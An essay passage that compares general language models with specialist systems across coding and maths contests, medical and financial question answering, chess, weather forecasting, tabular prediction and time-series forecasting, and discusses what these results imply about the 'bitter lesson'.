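General models have since overtaken the best human contestants. At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system placed sixth against the 330 human entrants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) finals, where the best human team solved eleven. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said that the company had used general-purpose reasoning models, none of them trained specifically for the ICPC (quoted in Willison, 2025).

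That does not rule out extensive training on programming. Google was more explicit about its entry, a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which solved ten of the twelve problems. Lin and Cheng (2025) say in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that reinforcement learning had included some of the hardest problems programmers have faced. Several copies of the model proposed solutions, ran tests and improved on one another's attempts. Gemini is a general model, but its programming skill came partly from the kind of training a specialist would get. The organizers confirmed that its solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

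In July 2026, OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. One division asks for exact solutions to mathematically difficult problems, and the other for the best score on an open-ended task. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that a year earlier OpenAI came second in the open-ended division, and its models were not good enough to enter the other. In 2026 its system solved all five problems in the exact division, including two that none of the twelve human finalists solved. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program for using more compute during the contest. He said OpenAI could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier. OpenAI sponsored the event, though the problems were unusually hard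 even by AtCoder's standards.

These results show how quickly general models improved, but the models competed against people, not specialized models. Nobody entered a specialized model trained on the same budget as GPT-5.6, so the results don't show whether one would have done better or worse.

### Nvidia's specialist at the 2026 olympiad

Nvidia unofficially entered a specialist system in the 2026 IOI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), the company's own account, reports that it scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human contestant scored 498.27, according to both that paper and Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). Nvidia's team ran the system during the contest and followed the rules on time, submissions and internet access, but the organizers did not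 supervise it. The system also used up to 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at once, so it did not compete with equal resources.

The specialist, Ultra-CC, began as a general Nvidia model called Nemotron-3-Ultra. For the olympiad, the researchers fine-tuned it on contest solutions written by GLM-5.2, a general model from another developer. They also designed a procedure with five rounds of submissions. In each of the first four, the system generated 200 programs per problem and submitted ten that differed from one another. It then prompted the model again with their scores and some of the best attempts. In the last round it generated 1,000 programs and tested them on inputs of its own before choosing the final ten.

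The procedure mattered mainly because the rules allow only 50 submissions. On the 2025 problems, an earlier version of Ultra-CC earned about 304 points with a single attempt at each problem. It earned 502 with the procedure, which generated 1,000 programs for each problem in five rounds of 200. Submitting 200 independent attempts at each problem would have earned 505, but the rules forbid it. The procedure nearly matched that score within the submission limit, though it generated five times as many programs.

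Ficek and colleagues' single-attempt tests are more useful for judging specialization because they include the same model before and after specialized training. Nvidia's small model, Nano, uses 3 billion parameters per token, and Ultra uses 55 billion. "CC" marks the versions that the researchers trained for competitive programming.

| Model | Kind | IOI 2025, share of points | ICPC 2025, problems solved | LiveCodeBench Pro, problems solved |
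|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | General | 21.7% | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| Nano-CC | Specialist | 48.5% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| Ultra | General | 45.5% | 54.0% | 72.6% |
| Ultra-CC | Specialist | 50.7% | 57.4% | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 66.0% | 65.7% | 83.8% |

Specialized training improved both of Nvidia's models on all three tests. It also brought Nano-CC close to a general model that uses about eighteen times as many parameters per token, and Nano-CC beat that model on the olympiad problems. These results are a strong argument for a specialist when a developer needs a program that only solves contest problems and is cheap to run.

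On the olympiad problems, specialization raised Nano's score by 26.8 percentage points but raised that of Ultra, the larger model, by only 5.2. This could mean that specialization loses value as general models improve, but it could also reflect differences in training. Nano trained on 1.2 million worked solutions three times and then had reinforcement learning, whereas Ultra trained on about 478,000 solutions once. The quality of the solutions also mattered. The specialists in the table learned from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's solutions. Training on GLM-5.2's solutions instead gave Ultra-CC a score of 59.4%, 13.9 points above Ultra.

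Even that version scored less than GLM-5.2, the general model used as its teacher. It is unclear whether GLM-5.2 would have won the olympiad, because the researchers did not report its results with the five-round procedure, and a model that does better on one attempt does not always gain more from many. The number of attempts mattered enough in the contest that Nvidia stored Ultra-CC's parameters with less precision, which lowered its score on single attempts from 59.4% to 52.8% but made it generate text 3.7 times as fast.

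The best human lost to a specialist, but Nvidia had made that specialist from one general model and trained it on the output of another. A supporter of the single-model reading can point out that GLM-5.2 beat the specialist on single attempts. Goldfeder and colleagues can reply that Ultra beat neither of its own specialized versions. Giving GLM-5.2 the same training in contest problems and seeing whether it improves would settle the matter.

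### From specialists to general models at the mathematical olympiad

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Google DeepMind used two specialist systems, AlphaProof for writing formal proofs and AlphaGeometry 2 for solving geometry problems. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language. The two systems together then solved four of the six problems over two to three days, enough for a silver medal, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*.

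A year later, general language models did better without the translation. OpenAI's experimental model solved five problems in the two sessions of four and a half hours that human contestants get. It had no tools and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. In an announcement quoted by Willison, OpenAI's Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation when answering, not a "narrow, task-specific methodology". Google's Gemini Deep Think also solved five, and both models scored 35 points out of 42, as Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The organizers certified Gemini's result, but three former medallists graded OpenAI's, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World’s Top Coding Contest*.

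General models largely replaced specialists inside Google DeepMind, which changed its approach within a year. But the results are not directly comparable, because the problems were different and the general models had an extra year of research behind them. None of these reports gives the amount of compute either approach used, and it can't be worked out from the hours taken, because a company can run many copies of a model at once. The systems also produced different kinds of proof. A computer can check every step of one of AlphaProof's proofs, whereas an expert has to read a proof in ordinary language and may miss a mistake. A mathematician who needs certainty might therefore have preferred AlphaProof even in 2025.

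In July 2026, two Chinese companies reported perfect scores, Huawei for its system Celia and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) for its model dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score. The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished, and Xiaohongshu said it had submitted its solutions to the organizers for grading.

Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, reported that four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the mathematics start-up Axiom Math, also scored 42 in a test he ran himself. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude graded the answers, so those scores deserve less trust than the organizers' marks would.

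Axiom Math's specialized prover and general models from OpenAI and Google have all produced formal proofs for all six problems of the 2026 olympiad, so its results can no longer show which kind of system is better. Their costs may still differ, but few developers publish them.

### h1: simple loops against hand-designed workflows

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) do report costs in *h1* and address the bitter lesson directly. They study formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Developers had been building workflows around language models for this task. A program might plan the proof, divide it into smaller statements, assign an agent to each and combine the results. Moalla and colleagues asked whether a model would do as well if it simply kept trying.

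Their system, h1, works as follows:

1. The model edits a file that contains the statement to prove. After every edit, Lean reports the errors and what remains to be proved. The model can also search a library of known results and test fragments of a proof.
2. When the model submits the file, or reaches a limit on the number of turns, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement.
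3. If the proof fails, a language model summarizes what worked, what did not and which known results were useful.
4. The model continues from the current file with this summary, until it succeeds or reaches a spending limit.

The loop does not specify how the model should divide up a proof or in what order it should work. Moalla and colleagues used the same language model for h1 and the rival workflow in three of their comparisons.

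| Problems | Language model in both systems | Workflow | h1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 672 university contest problems | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect: 597 solved, $1.47 per problem | 598 solved, $1.08 per problem |
| Five open problems posed by Paul Erdős | Gemini 3.1 Pro | AlphaProof Nexus: 76% of attempts succeeded, $317 per success | 82.5% succeeded, $121 per success |
| 23 theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam | Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 10 solved, $118.35 per success | 9 solved, $43.92 per success |

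The first comparison is the most convincing because it covers the most problems, although some of the costs are estimates. Goedel-Architect's score is also the best of four runs that started from informal proofs, while h1 had one run. The comparison on Erdős problems leaves out a sixth problem, which AlphaProof Nexus solved. All sixteen of h1's attempts at it ended because Lean timed out. Including that problem would make h1 look worse, but its lower cost on the other five would still be an advantage.

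Both sides of each row use the same general model and differ mainly in how much of the method people designed, so these tests do not compare general models with narrow ones. The AlphaProof Nexus workflow also uses AlphaProof, so in that comparison the general model had help from a specialized prover, which h1 did not. A win for h1 would support Sutton's claim about human knowledge, which the two readings share. It would not show whether a model trained only on mathematics would have done better than DeepSeek V4 Flash or Gemini.

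Moalla and colleagues also point out that a weak baseline can make such workflows seem more necessary than they are, as happened with Goedel-Architect. Its developers had compared it with a simple baseline that solved only 54.5% of a sample of the contest problems, even with 32 attempts at each. With the same model, h1 solved 89% of the full set in one run.

The simple loop sometimes needed a better model to match other systems. Numina solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam, a contest for university students, by combining three general models. For the hardest problem, it used a special workflow with a budget of $1,000. GPT-5.2 in h1 also solved all twelve and spent $81.52 on the hardest. But h1 with Claude Opus 4.5, Numina's main model, solved only seven. Numina's other models therefore contributed to its result, and h1 matched it without them only by switching to GPT-5.2.

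Similarly, MerLean's lead disappeared when h1 switched to Claude Opus 4.8 and proved 13 theorems. Moalla and colleagues see this as an example of the bitter lesson, because a better model improved the results without any change to the loop. They accept that MerLean would probably improve with the new model too, but they predict that the gap will keep shrinking as models learn the strategies that workflows now prescribe. The comparison can't confirm this prediction, because only h1 used the new model.

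*h1* includes comparisons in which a cheap general model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, beat specialized learned models. On 100 research problems that mathematicians had already solved, it matched AlphaProof's published score of 50 with a spending limit of about $0.30 per problem and reached 64 with a limit of $4.89. On a set of advanced algebra problems, it solved 43, compared with a published score of 34 for Leanstral 1.5, a model trained for Lean.

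These results still reflect several causes at once. AlphaProof and Leanstral got their scores outside h1, and the choice of loop affects the score. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, solved 18 problems out of 100 in another simple loop, AxProverBase, and 69 in h1 with the same spending limit. Moalla and colleagues also do not report the compute that AlphaProof needed. The research problems already had published solutions in ordinary language, so a broad language model might have read some of them and needed only to translate the argument into Lean. That would be a benefit of breadth for someone who wants a checked proof, but it would not show that the general model was better at discovering one.

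The 236 open problems that the researchers also tried are a better test. GPT-5.6 Sol in h1 settled eight of them. Its other attempts included several short disproofs of statements that people had translated into Lean incorrectly, such as a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing condition. *h1* gives no score for a specialist on the whole set, so the result shows what a general model can do, but not that a specialist would have settled fewer problems.

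The researchers still relied on some human design. They wrote h1's tools and its instructions not to give up on a problem just because it is unsolved. Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 of the 100 contest problems with the tools for searching and testing, and 49 without them. Moalla and colleagues defend this design by quoting Sutton's remark that knowledge and computation need not conflict. It helps the model check its work but does not tell it which proof to look for. They suggest that models may eventually build such tools themselves.

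### Medicine: Med-PaLM 2 and Medprompt

In 2023, Google's Med-PaLM 2 was among the best systems for answering medical exam questions. It was the general model PaLM 2 with further training on medical questions. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) tested whether GPT-4, which had no such special training, could do better with the right prompts.

*From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes the three parts of the method, Medprompt. For each question, it finds similar questions and puts them in the prompt as worked examples. GPT-4 itself writes the reasoning for these examples, then reasons through the new question step by step. Finally, Medprompt runs the question several times with the answer choices in a different order and combines the results, which reduces the effect of any preference for, say, the first option.

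GPT-4 with Medprompt set records on all nine medical question sets tested. On MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, it was the first system to score above 90%. It made 27% fewer errors there than the best specialist method, which implies that the previous best score was about 86%. It also called the model about a tenth as often as Med-PaLM 2's method did.

A general model clearly beat a strong medical one here, without prompts written by doctors. But the two models came from different companies, and neither company had disclosed its model's size or training compute. GPT-4 may have been a better model to start with. Testing PaLM 2 with Medprompt would help separate the causes, because if it matched Med-PaLM 2, the medical training was unnecessary. So would giving GPT-4 medical training. If it improved, specialization would still be worth something, even though Med-PaLM 2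 lost.

Medprompt also specializes GPT-4 in a way, by giving it worked examples of medical questions to draw on when it answers. The same model can still answer legal questions. On the methods-only reading, this is still one general model, but it suggests that some domain data can help even a model with no specialized training.

GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 are now old, and multiple-choice exams resemble only part of a doctor's work. A specialist might be more useful for reading one hospital's records, or for a task where exam questions are a poor guide. A current test should compare a general model with a medically trained copy of itself, on patients' cases that neither has seen. Unlike GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2, the two would then have the same base model, from the same date.

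### Finance: BloombergGPT and GPT-4

The financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT in March 2023, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. Bloomberg trained its 50-billion-parameter model on a mixture of financial and general text. According to *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), BloombergGPT did much better than earlier models on financial tasks and at least as well on some general ones. People now often cite it as a specialist that GPT-4 made obsolete.

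BloombergGPT is an awkward example for either side. It was trained on mixed data, which made it a fairly broad language model with extra weight on finance, not a system devoted to one task. Its early success supports the view that domain data help when models are otherwise similar. GPT-4 was almost certainly much larger, although OpenAI did not publish its size, so a win for GPT-4 could reflect scale as easily as breadth. The two models date from nearly the same time, which is rare among these cases, but they did not use similar amounts of compute.

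The data were also unequal, and favoured the specialist. Bloomberg owns financial documents that OpenAI could not use, and it tested BloombergGPT partly on internal tasks. Public tests, such as judging whether a headline is good or bad news for a company, may need little of this private data, so GPT-4 could win on them and still be worse at a job that depends on Bloomberg's own records.

Bloomberg's decision to train its own model instead of adapting somebody else's probably mattered more in the long run than its decision to specialize. A company that trains a financial model from scratch has to pay to train another one to keep up with better general models. If it adapts a general model, it can reuse its financial data on the next one, much as Nvidia's team improved Ultra-CC by replacing its teacher model. General models can therefore displace a particular specialist without making its data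 useless. Whether the adapted model stays ahead depends on how much those data still add to a stronger base model, which GPT-4's lead over BloombergGPT does not measure.

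## General models against specialists in chess, weather, tables and time series

General language models now win programming contests, but as of late 2026 they are still far behind the best specialist chess models. The leading weather forecasts come from models that predict only the weather or other parts of the Earth system. One broad model has overtaken narrow ones at predicting from small tables of data, but it works only on tables and is not a language model.

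When a general model loses to a specialist, the result is more informative if its developers trained it hard for the task, because its breadth may then be the reason it lost. If they never trained it for the task, the result shows only that the model didn't pick up the skill while learning other things.

### Chess without help

In November 2026 the best language models played chess about as well as a strong club player. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard, estimates each model's strength from games against other models and against programs with fixed ratings. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the language models with a rating of 2243 on the scale used by the chess website Lichess, or about 2132 on that of FIDE, the international chess federation. It had played only 13 games, so its true Lichess rating could plausibly be between 2038 and 2449. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was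 rated 1996 after 61 games.

Stockfish, the leading chess program, was rated above 3700 by August 2025, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. That rating comes from a different pool of players, so the gap of 1,500 points is approximate. In the Elo system used for chess ratings, a player rated *d* points below an opponent expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. For a gap of 1,500, that is about one point in every 5,600 games.

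Chess ratings for the same language model vary widely between tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a rating of 2178 on the Lichess-based leaderboard. In *AI Benchmark Digest*, Doroshenko (2026) recorded its April rating on another leaderboard as 1869, and its rating in *ChessBench* (2026) is only 1149. The tests use different scales and opponents. How long a model reasons before each move can matter even more. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro has a rating of 1963 at its high reasoning setting and 623 at its medium one.

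In its summary of *ChessBench*, Anthropic's Claude attributes the weak play to models losing track of the board. Giving a version of Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. Losing track of the board was probably a large part of the problem for many models, but it can't explain the whole gap. Gemini 4 Carbon's first choice of move was legal 99.8% of the time on the Lichess-based leaderboard, yet the model was still much weaker than Stockfish.

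Language models have recently overtaken one kind of chess specialist. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models in more than 800 games, and none beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates amateur players. Some lost to an opponent that played random moves. By November, 15 entries on the Lichess-based leaderboard ranked above Maia-1900, a stronger version, although several were the same model at different settings. However, Maia's developers wanted it to play like a person rather than win as often as possible.

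### Chess with an engine, search or training

A language model that can run other programs could play exactly as well as Stockfish by running it and copying its moves. Rezaee calls this orchestration and distinguishes it from replacement, because the specialist still does the calculation. A test of the language model's own chess has to rule this out. Chessdom reported that the models had no tools and nothing to check their moves at the Kaggle Game Arena exhibition tournament in August 2025, which OpenAI's o3 won without losing a game.

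In some tests, the model gets help from a chess engine. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was about level with a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2200, but Gemini chose its moves from the 20 that Stockfish ranked highest. Gemini still had to choose well, since most of the other models had the same help and lost heavily to a much weaker Stockfish. Even so, the result does not mean that Gemini could reach 2200 by itself.

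Search can also make a language model much stronger. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes work by Schultz and colleagues, who combined a language model with search in chess, Connect Four and two other games. In one version, a separate program ran the search, and in the other, the model wrote out the tree of possible moves itself. The combination reached grandmaster level at chess while considering closer to the number of positions a human player would consider.

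Specialized training can also make a language model strong at chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) trained a Llama language model on chess and estimated its rating at 2630. The model won or drew more than half its games against a limited Stockfish rated about 2500. The language-model architecture therefore doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra is below 2000. More chess training would probably help Astra a great deal, though even the specialized Llama model was about a thousand points below the full Stockfish.

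Language models have lost to strong chess programs, but they have had far less practice at chess than AlphaZero. A better test of breadth would be to train a general model on millions of chess games while continuing to train it on everything else, then compare it with a network of the same size trained only on chess.

### Weather: learned forecasts against physics

For decades, meteorologists have forecast the weather by dividing the atmosphere into a grid and using supercomputers to solve the equations of motion, heat and moisture for each cell. Developers of learned forecasters instead train a network on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one, without using those equations. They feed each prediction back into the network to forecast further ahead.

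*AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026) lists the results that first made this approach convincing. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, beat the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on more than 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip. GenCast followed in 2024. It produces many possible forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is, and it beat ECMWF's equivalent on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. Both percentages come from Google DeepMind's own papers.

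ECMWF now runs a learned system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one, IFS. It released new versions of both on 12 May 2026, and the shared developer and release date make comparing them unusually fair. ECMWF (2026) reports that the new AIFS predicts waves several days ahead substantially better than the new IFS, and that its forecasts of snow cover are closer to observations. IFS had also been improving. ECMWF says an earlier upgrade cut the number of large errors in its temperature and wind forecasts by about 10% in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics.

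Google released its current system, WeatherNext 3, in September 2026. *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (Google, 2026) says the system makes a new forecast every hour and predicts surface temperature on a 5-kilometre grid. It also says the system ranks first on a live leaderboard run by the company Brightband, which scores physics-based and learned forecasts against real observations. Gear Live (2026) checked the leaderboard and confirmed the ranking. A live test has an advantage over most tests of language models because nobody can train a system on weather that has not happened yet.

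Learned forecasters also predict the paths of tropical cyclones well. Google reports that a version of its previous model improved forecasts of both path and intensity by a full day, so a four-day forecast would be about as accurate as a three-day forecast had been. Google DeepMind (2026) compares the gain to ten years of progress at the rate of the past two decades.

Older learned systems, at least, are weak at forecasting record-breaking weather. Zhongwei Zhang of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and his colleagues tested GraphCast and two Chinese systems, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on about 160,000 heat records and 33,000 cold records, as well as wind records. Lee reports that ECMWF's physics-based forecast was consistently better for all three. This makes sense, because a record is more extreme than anything seen before at that place, while the physical equations still apply. The study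 did not include WeatherNext 3 or the new AIFS, so it does not show whether they have the same weakness.

Most learned forecasters also depend on the physics-based systems. They train on estimates of the atmosphere that combine observations with a short physics-based forecast, and they start each forecast from one of these estimates. WeatherNext 3 adds live satellite images and readings from weather stations but still uses the estimates. ECMWF is experimenting with a system that doesn't use them, described in *From observations to forecasts* (2026).

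None of these weather comparisons included a general language model, so they don't show language models losing to specialists at forecasting, as they have at chess. The comparisons were between learned specialists and mainly hand-built systems, so both readings of the bitter lesson predict the outcome. Google's general model, Gemini, doesn't compete with WeatherNext 3, which Google announced would supply forecasts to the Gemini app.

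### Aurora and degrees of breadth

Microsoft's Aurora is broader than GraphCast. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter network trained on more than a million hours of data about the Earth. The developers fine-tuned it separately for air quality, ocean waves, cyclone tracks and detailed weather forecasts. Its five-day cyclone tracks were more accurate than those of seven forecasting centres in every comparison.

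Aurora's training data were also more varied than GraphCast's. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), a study of learned forecasts during the South Asian monsoon, they included reconstructions of past weather, European and American forecasts, climate simulations and data on atmospheric chemistry. Transfer between these subjects is plausible because they are closely related. Wind, for example, carries pollution and raises waves. But the cyclone result does not show how much transfer there was. To measure that, the developers would have to compare Aurora with a network of the same size trained only to predict cyclones.

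Aurora takes in quantities such as temperature, wind and pressure at points on a map and predicts their later values. It can't translate a sentence or play chess, so it is a specialist compared with Gemini, though it is more general than GraphCast. Whether its success counts for or against specialization therefore depends on which of the two we compare it with.

If broader models keep winning, but only within groups of related tasks, the result would be one model for the Earth, another for chemistry and another for text. That would be fewer models than one per task, but more than the one that the single-model reading predicts. Aurora is evidence that developers can usefully combine neighbouring tasks. Its developers have not tried adding distant tasks, so it doesn't show whether they should.

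### One model for many tables

On tables of data, a broad model now matches narrow ones and often beats them. Suppose a hospital has recorded the ages and test results of 300 patients, and whether they relapsed, and wants to predict relapse in new patients. It would usually train a program such as XGBoost on those 300 rows. XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. This produces a learned specialist that is useful only for that table.

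TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues developed, works differently. Its developers trained it once, on a huge number of artificial tables, and it can then handle real tables it has never seen:

1. A program invents a random network of causes and effects. For example, one quantity might raise a second, which together with a third determines a fourth.
2. The program uses this network to generate a table, then hides some of the values in one column.
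3. TabPFN predicts the hidden values from the rest of the table, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the error.
4. After many such tables, the developers fix the parameters. A user gives TabPFN the 300 patients and a new one, and it predicts the missing value directly.

TabPFN has learned how to find patterns in a table, much as a language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Its training includes no hospital data. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) uses versions 3 and 3.5 to predict the properties of materials such as explosives, and notes that TabPFN takes a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost. TabPFN also predicts a range of likely values instead of a single number.

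Rezaee reports that the original TabPFN outperformed programs like XGBoost on small datasets. It also matched systems that automatically try and tune many methods, while running 230 times as fast. People now use one set of parameters in very different fields. The technical reports *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) and *TabPFN-3* (2026) list uses in diagnosing heart disease, recognizing respiratory illness from sounds, discovering drugs and predicting people's strength from their body measurements. Google and others have since built rivals, as *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) shows.

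XGBoost and TabPFN both learn from data, so comparing them gives better evidence for the value of breadth than any result in weather forecasting. The comparison also fits Hernandez and colleagues' finding, for Python, that pretraining helps most when the target data are scarce. With 300 patients, XGBoost has very little to learn from, while TabPFN has already learned many kinds of pattern in pretraining.

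The advantage shrinks when new data differ from the old. Rezaee cites evaluations covering 142 datasets, in which broad models for tables did best on small and medium-sized datasets whose new rows resembled the old ones. When the new rows came from a later period or a different group, decision trees and other methods often did as well or better. A hospital that wanted to predict relapses ten years from now, or at another hospital, might do better with a specialist model.

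General language models have a narrower advantage. A user can write each row of a table as a sentence and ask the model for the missing value. Rezaee finds that this works best with a handful of labelled examples, when what the model learned in training about, say, age and heart disease can make up for the lack of data. With more examples, decision trees perform better and use much less computation.

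Stronger claims for language models have fared poorly when other researchers checked them. Tabula-8B, a language model trained on tables, at first appeared to beat XGBoost and TabPFN by 5 to 15 percentage points. Other researchers then trained its base model to follow instructions, without showing it any tables, and this version reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average classification accuracy. They also found test material in Tabula-8B's training data. Much of its apparent skill with tables must therefore have come from something other than training on tables.

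### Forecasting with the language model removed

Time series are measurements taken at regular intervals, such as hourly electricity use. Several research groups have tried to forecast them with language models. They convert stretches of numbers into the kind of input a language model uses for words, pass them through the model and train a final layer to turn its output into a forecast. If such a system does well, the model's training on text may seem to have helped it recognize patterns over time.

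Tan and colleagues tested this in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024). They made three altered versions of each of three well-known systems, Time-LLM, GPT4TS and CALF. In the first, they removed the language model, so the input went straight to the final layer. In the second, they replaced it with a single attention layer, which lets the network combine information from different points in the series. In the third, they replaced it with a single transformer block. They initialised both replacements randomly and trained them with the rest of the system.

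The simplified systems beat the originals in most comparisons across thirteen datasets, according to Rezaee. They had far fewer parameters and took up to a thousand times less time to train and run. Tan and colleagues also kept the full language model but replaced everything it had learned with random numbers, and the forecasts were as good or better. So what these models had learned from text contributed almost nothing to forecasting, and their size did not help either.

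In another test, the researchers shuffled the input. This should ruin a forecast that depends on the order of events, but it barely changed the predictions. The original systems apparently made little use of that order, so their good scores were weak evidence that they had captured how the data changed over time.

These tests are strong evidence because they change one component and keep the task and data the same. However, they cover only three systems, all from 2024 or earlier, and each used the language model as part of a forecasting network. A current general model, given the news that a factory will close next week, could lower its forecast of electricity use. Tan and colleagues did not test the use of that kind of knowledge.

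The better forecasting systems that Rezaee describes are also general within their domain. Chronos and TiRex, for example, train on many different time series and can forecast new ones without further training. Neither uses a pretrained language model. As with TabPFN, developers achieved useful generality by training on many examples of one type of data.

### Rezaee's review and the experiment it proposes

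Rezaee's *The Illusion of Replacement*, a preprint from August 2026, covers nine types of data, including graphs, images, molecules and proteins. He concludes that language models have not generally replaced specialized architectures, but he also finds most of the evidence weak. Of the 43 studies his conclusions mainly rest on, 86% did not report enough to judge whether the systems had equal compute, and 88% did not address whether test material had leaked into the training data. Rezaee made these ratings alone, but if they are roughly right, many published wins for either side show little about which approach is better.

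He asks whether a model can use language to do what a specialized architecture does by design, which is slightly different from asking whether general models beat specialists. His review counts TabPFN as evidence against language models, but TabPFN is a broad model that beat narrow ones. So the review is a better argument against using language for everything than against broad models.

Rezaee also points out that a model may be able to explain a rule without following it. The order of the rows in a table usually does not matter, for example, and a language model can say so. But if it gives one prediction for a table and another after someone shuffles the rows, it has not applied the rule. He would measure this by finding the largest change in a model's output, *f*, over all the rearrangements, π, that should make no difference to an input *x*:

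max over π of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(π(*x*))|

A score of zero means the model fully satisfies the rule. A specialized architecture can guarantee this, for instance by summing the contributions of all the rows, since a sum is the same in any order.

To find out how much such guarantees are worth, Rezaee proposes a controlled experiment:

1. Researchers invent tasks whose rules they know exactly, so that no model can have seen the answers in training. The tasks range from simple to complex.
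2. They compare a language model with a specialized architecture that has the relevant rule built in, and give both the same information and number of examples.
3. They give the language model the rule in ordinary language, or show it worked examples.
4. They measure each system's error, as well as how far it violates the rule.
5. They calculate the gap, which is the language model's error minus the specialist's, at each level of complexity.

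Rezaee expects the gap to grow as tasks become more complex. A gap that stayed the same or went up and down would count against this prediction. Because the tasks are artificial, the result might not carry over to real ones, but the design would remove the leaked answers and unequal information that undermine most existing comparisons.

The experiment would still leave the question of breadth open, because if the specialist won, the reason could be either its built-in rule or its training on nothing but the task. A third system, an ordinary transformer without the rule, trained only on the task, would separate these explanations. If it did as well as the specialist, training on one task would be enough to explain the specialist's lead. If it did no better than the language model, the lead would probably be due to the built-in rule.

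### Whether the specialists' lead is temporary

Supporters of the single-model reading can accept all these results and still reasonably expect general models to catch up, given how fast such models improved at programming. But they need evidence that the gap is closing, and a general model's rising scores do not provide this by themselves, because specialists may be improving too. If a general model's error falls from 20% to 15% to 12% while a specialist's falls from 10% to 5% to 2%, the general model stays ten points behind throughout.

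Rezaee searched for studies that scaled up a language model and a matching specialist together and measured the gap between them, but found none. In the closest experiment, Brehmer and colleagues compared how well transformers with and without built-in symmetry predicted the motion of solid objects, using different amounts of compute. Neither transformer was a language model, but the experiment shows that researchers can measure such a gap.

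Chess has the most detailed record. The table gives ratings from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, using each model's highest-rated setting.

| Released | Model | Rating | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 |
| September 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 148 | 33 to 262 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1963 | 1813 to 2112 |
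| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 523 | 414 to 631 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 |

GPT-4 and o1 rank below a program that plays random moves, whose rating is fixed at 400 on this scale. The best models have since improved greatly, but not steadily. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, outranked every later OpenAI model on the list until September 2026, although its successors were much better at most other things. Chess strength evidently does not rise automatically with general ability, and it may depend heavily on how much chess was in each model's training data.

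Forecasts based on these ratings vary just as much. From o3 to Gemini 3 Pro, the rating rose 629 points in seven months. At that rate, language models would close the remaining gap of about 1,500 points in about a year and a half. From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon, the rating rose only 280 points in a year, and at that rate closing the gap would take more than five years. Both estimates assume that Stockfish doesn't improve. The leaderboard doesn't include Stockfish, so it doesn't show how the gap has changed.

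For tables, the trend favours broad models, though not language models. Rezaee reports that TabPFN's successors have extended the approach to datasets of up to 10,000 rows. He also cites an estimate by Ma and colleagues that the error of such models is proportional to their size to the power of −0.4. If that holds, a model ten times as large would have about 40% of the error. The estimate does not show whether broad models will overtake decision trees on large tables or on data that change over time.

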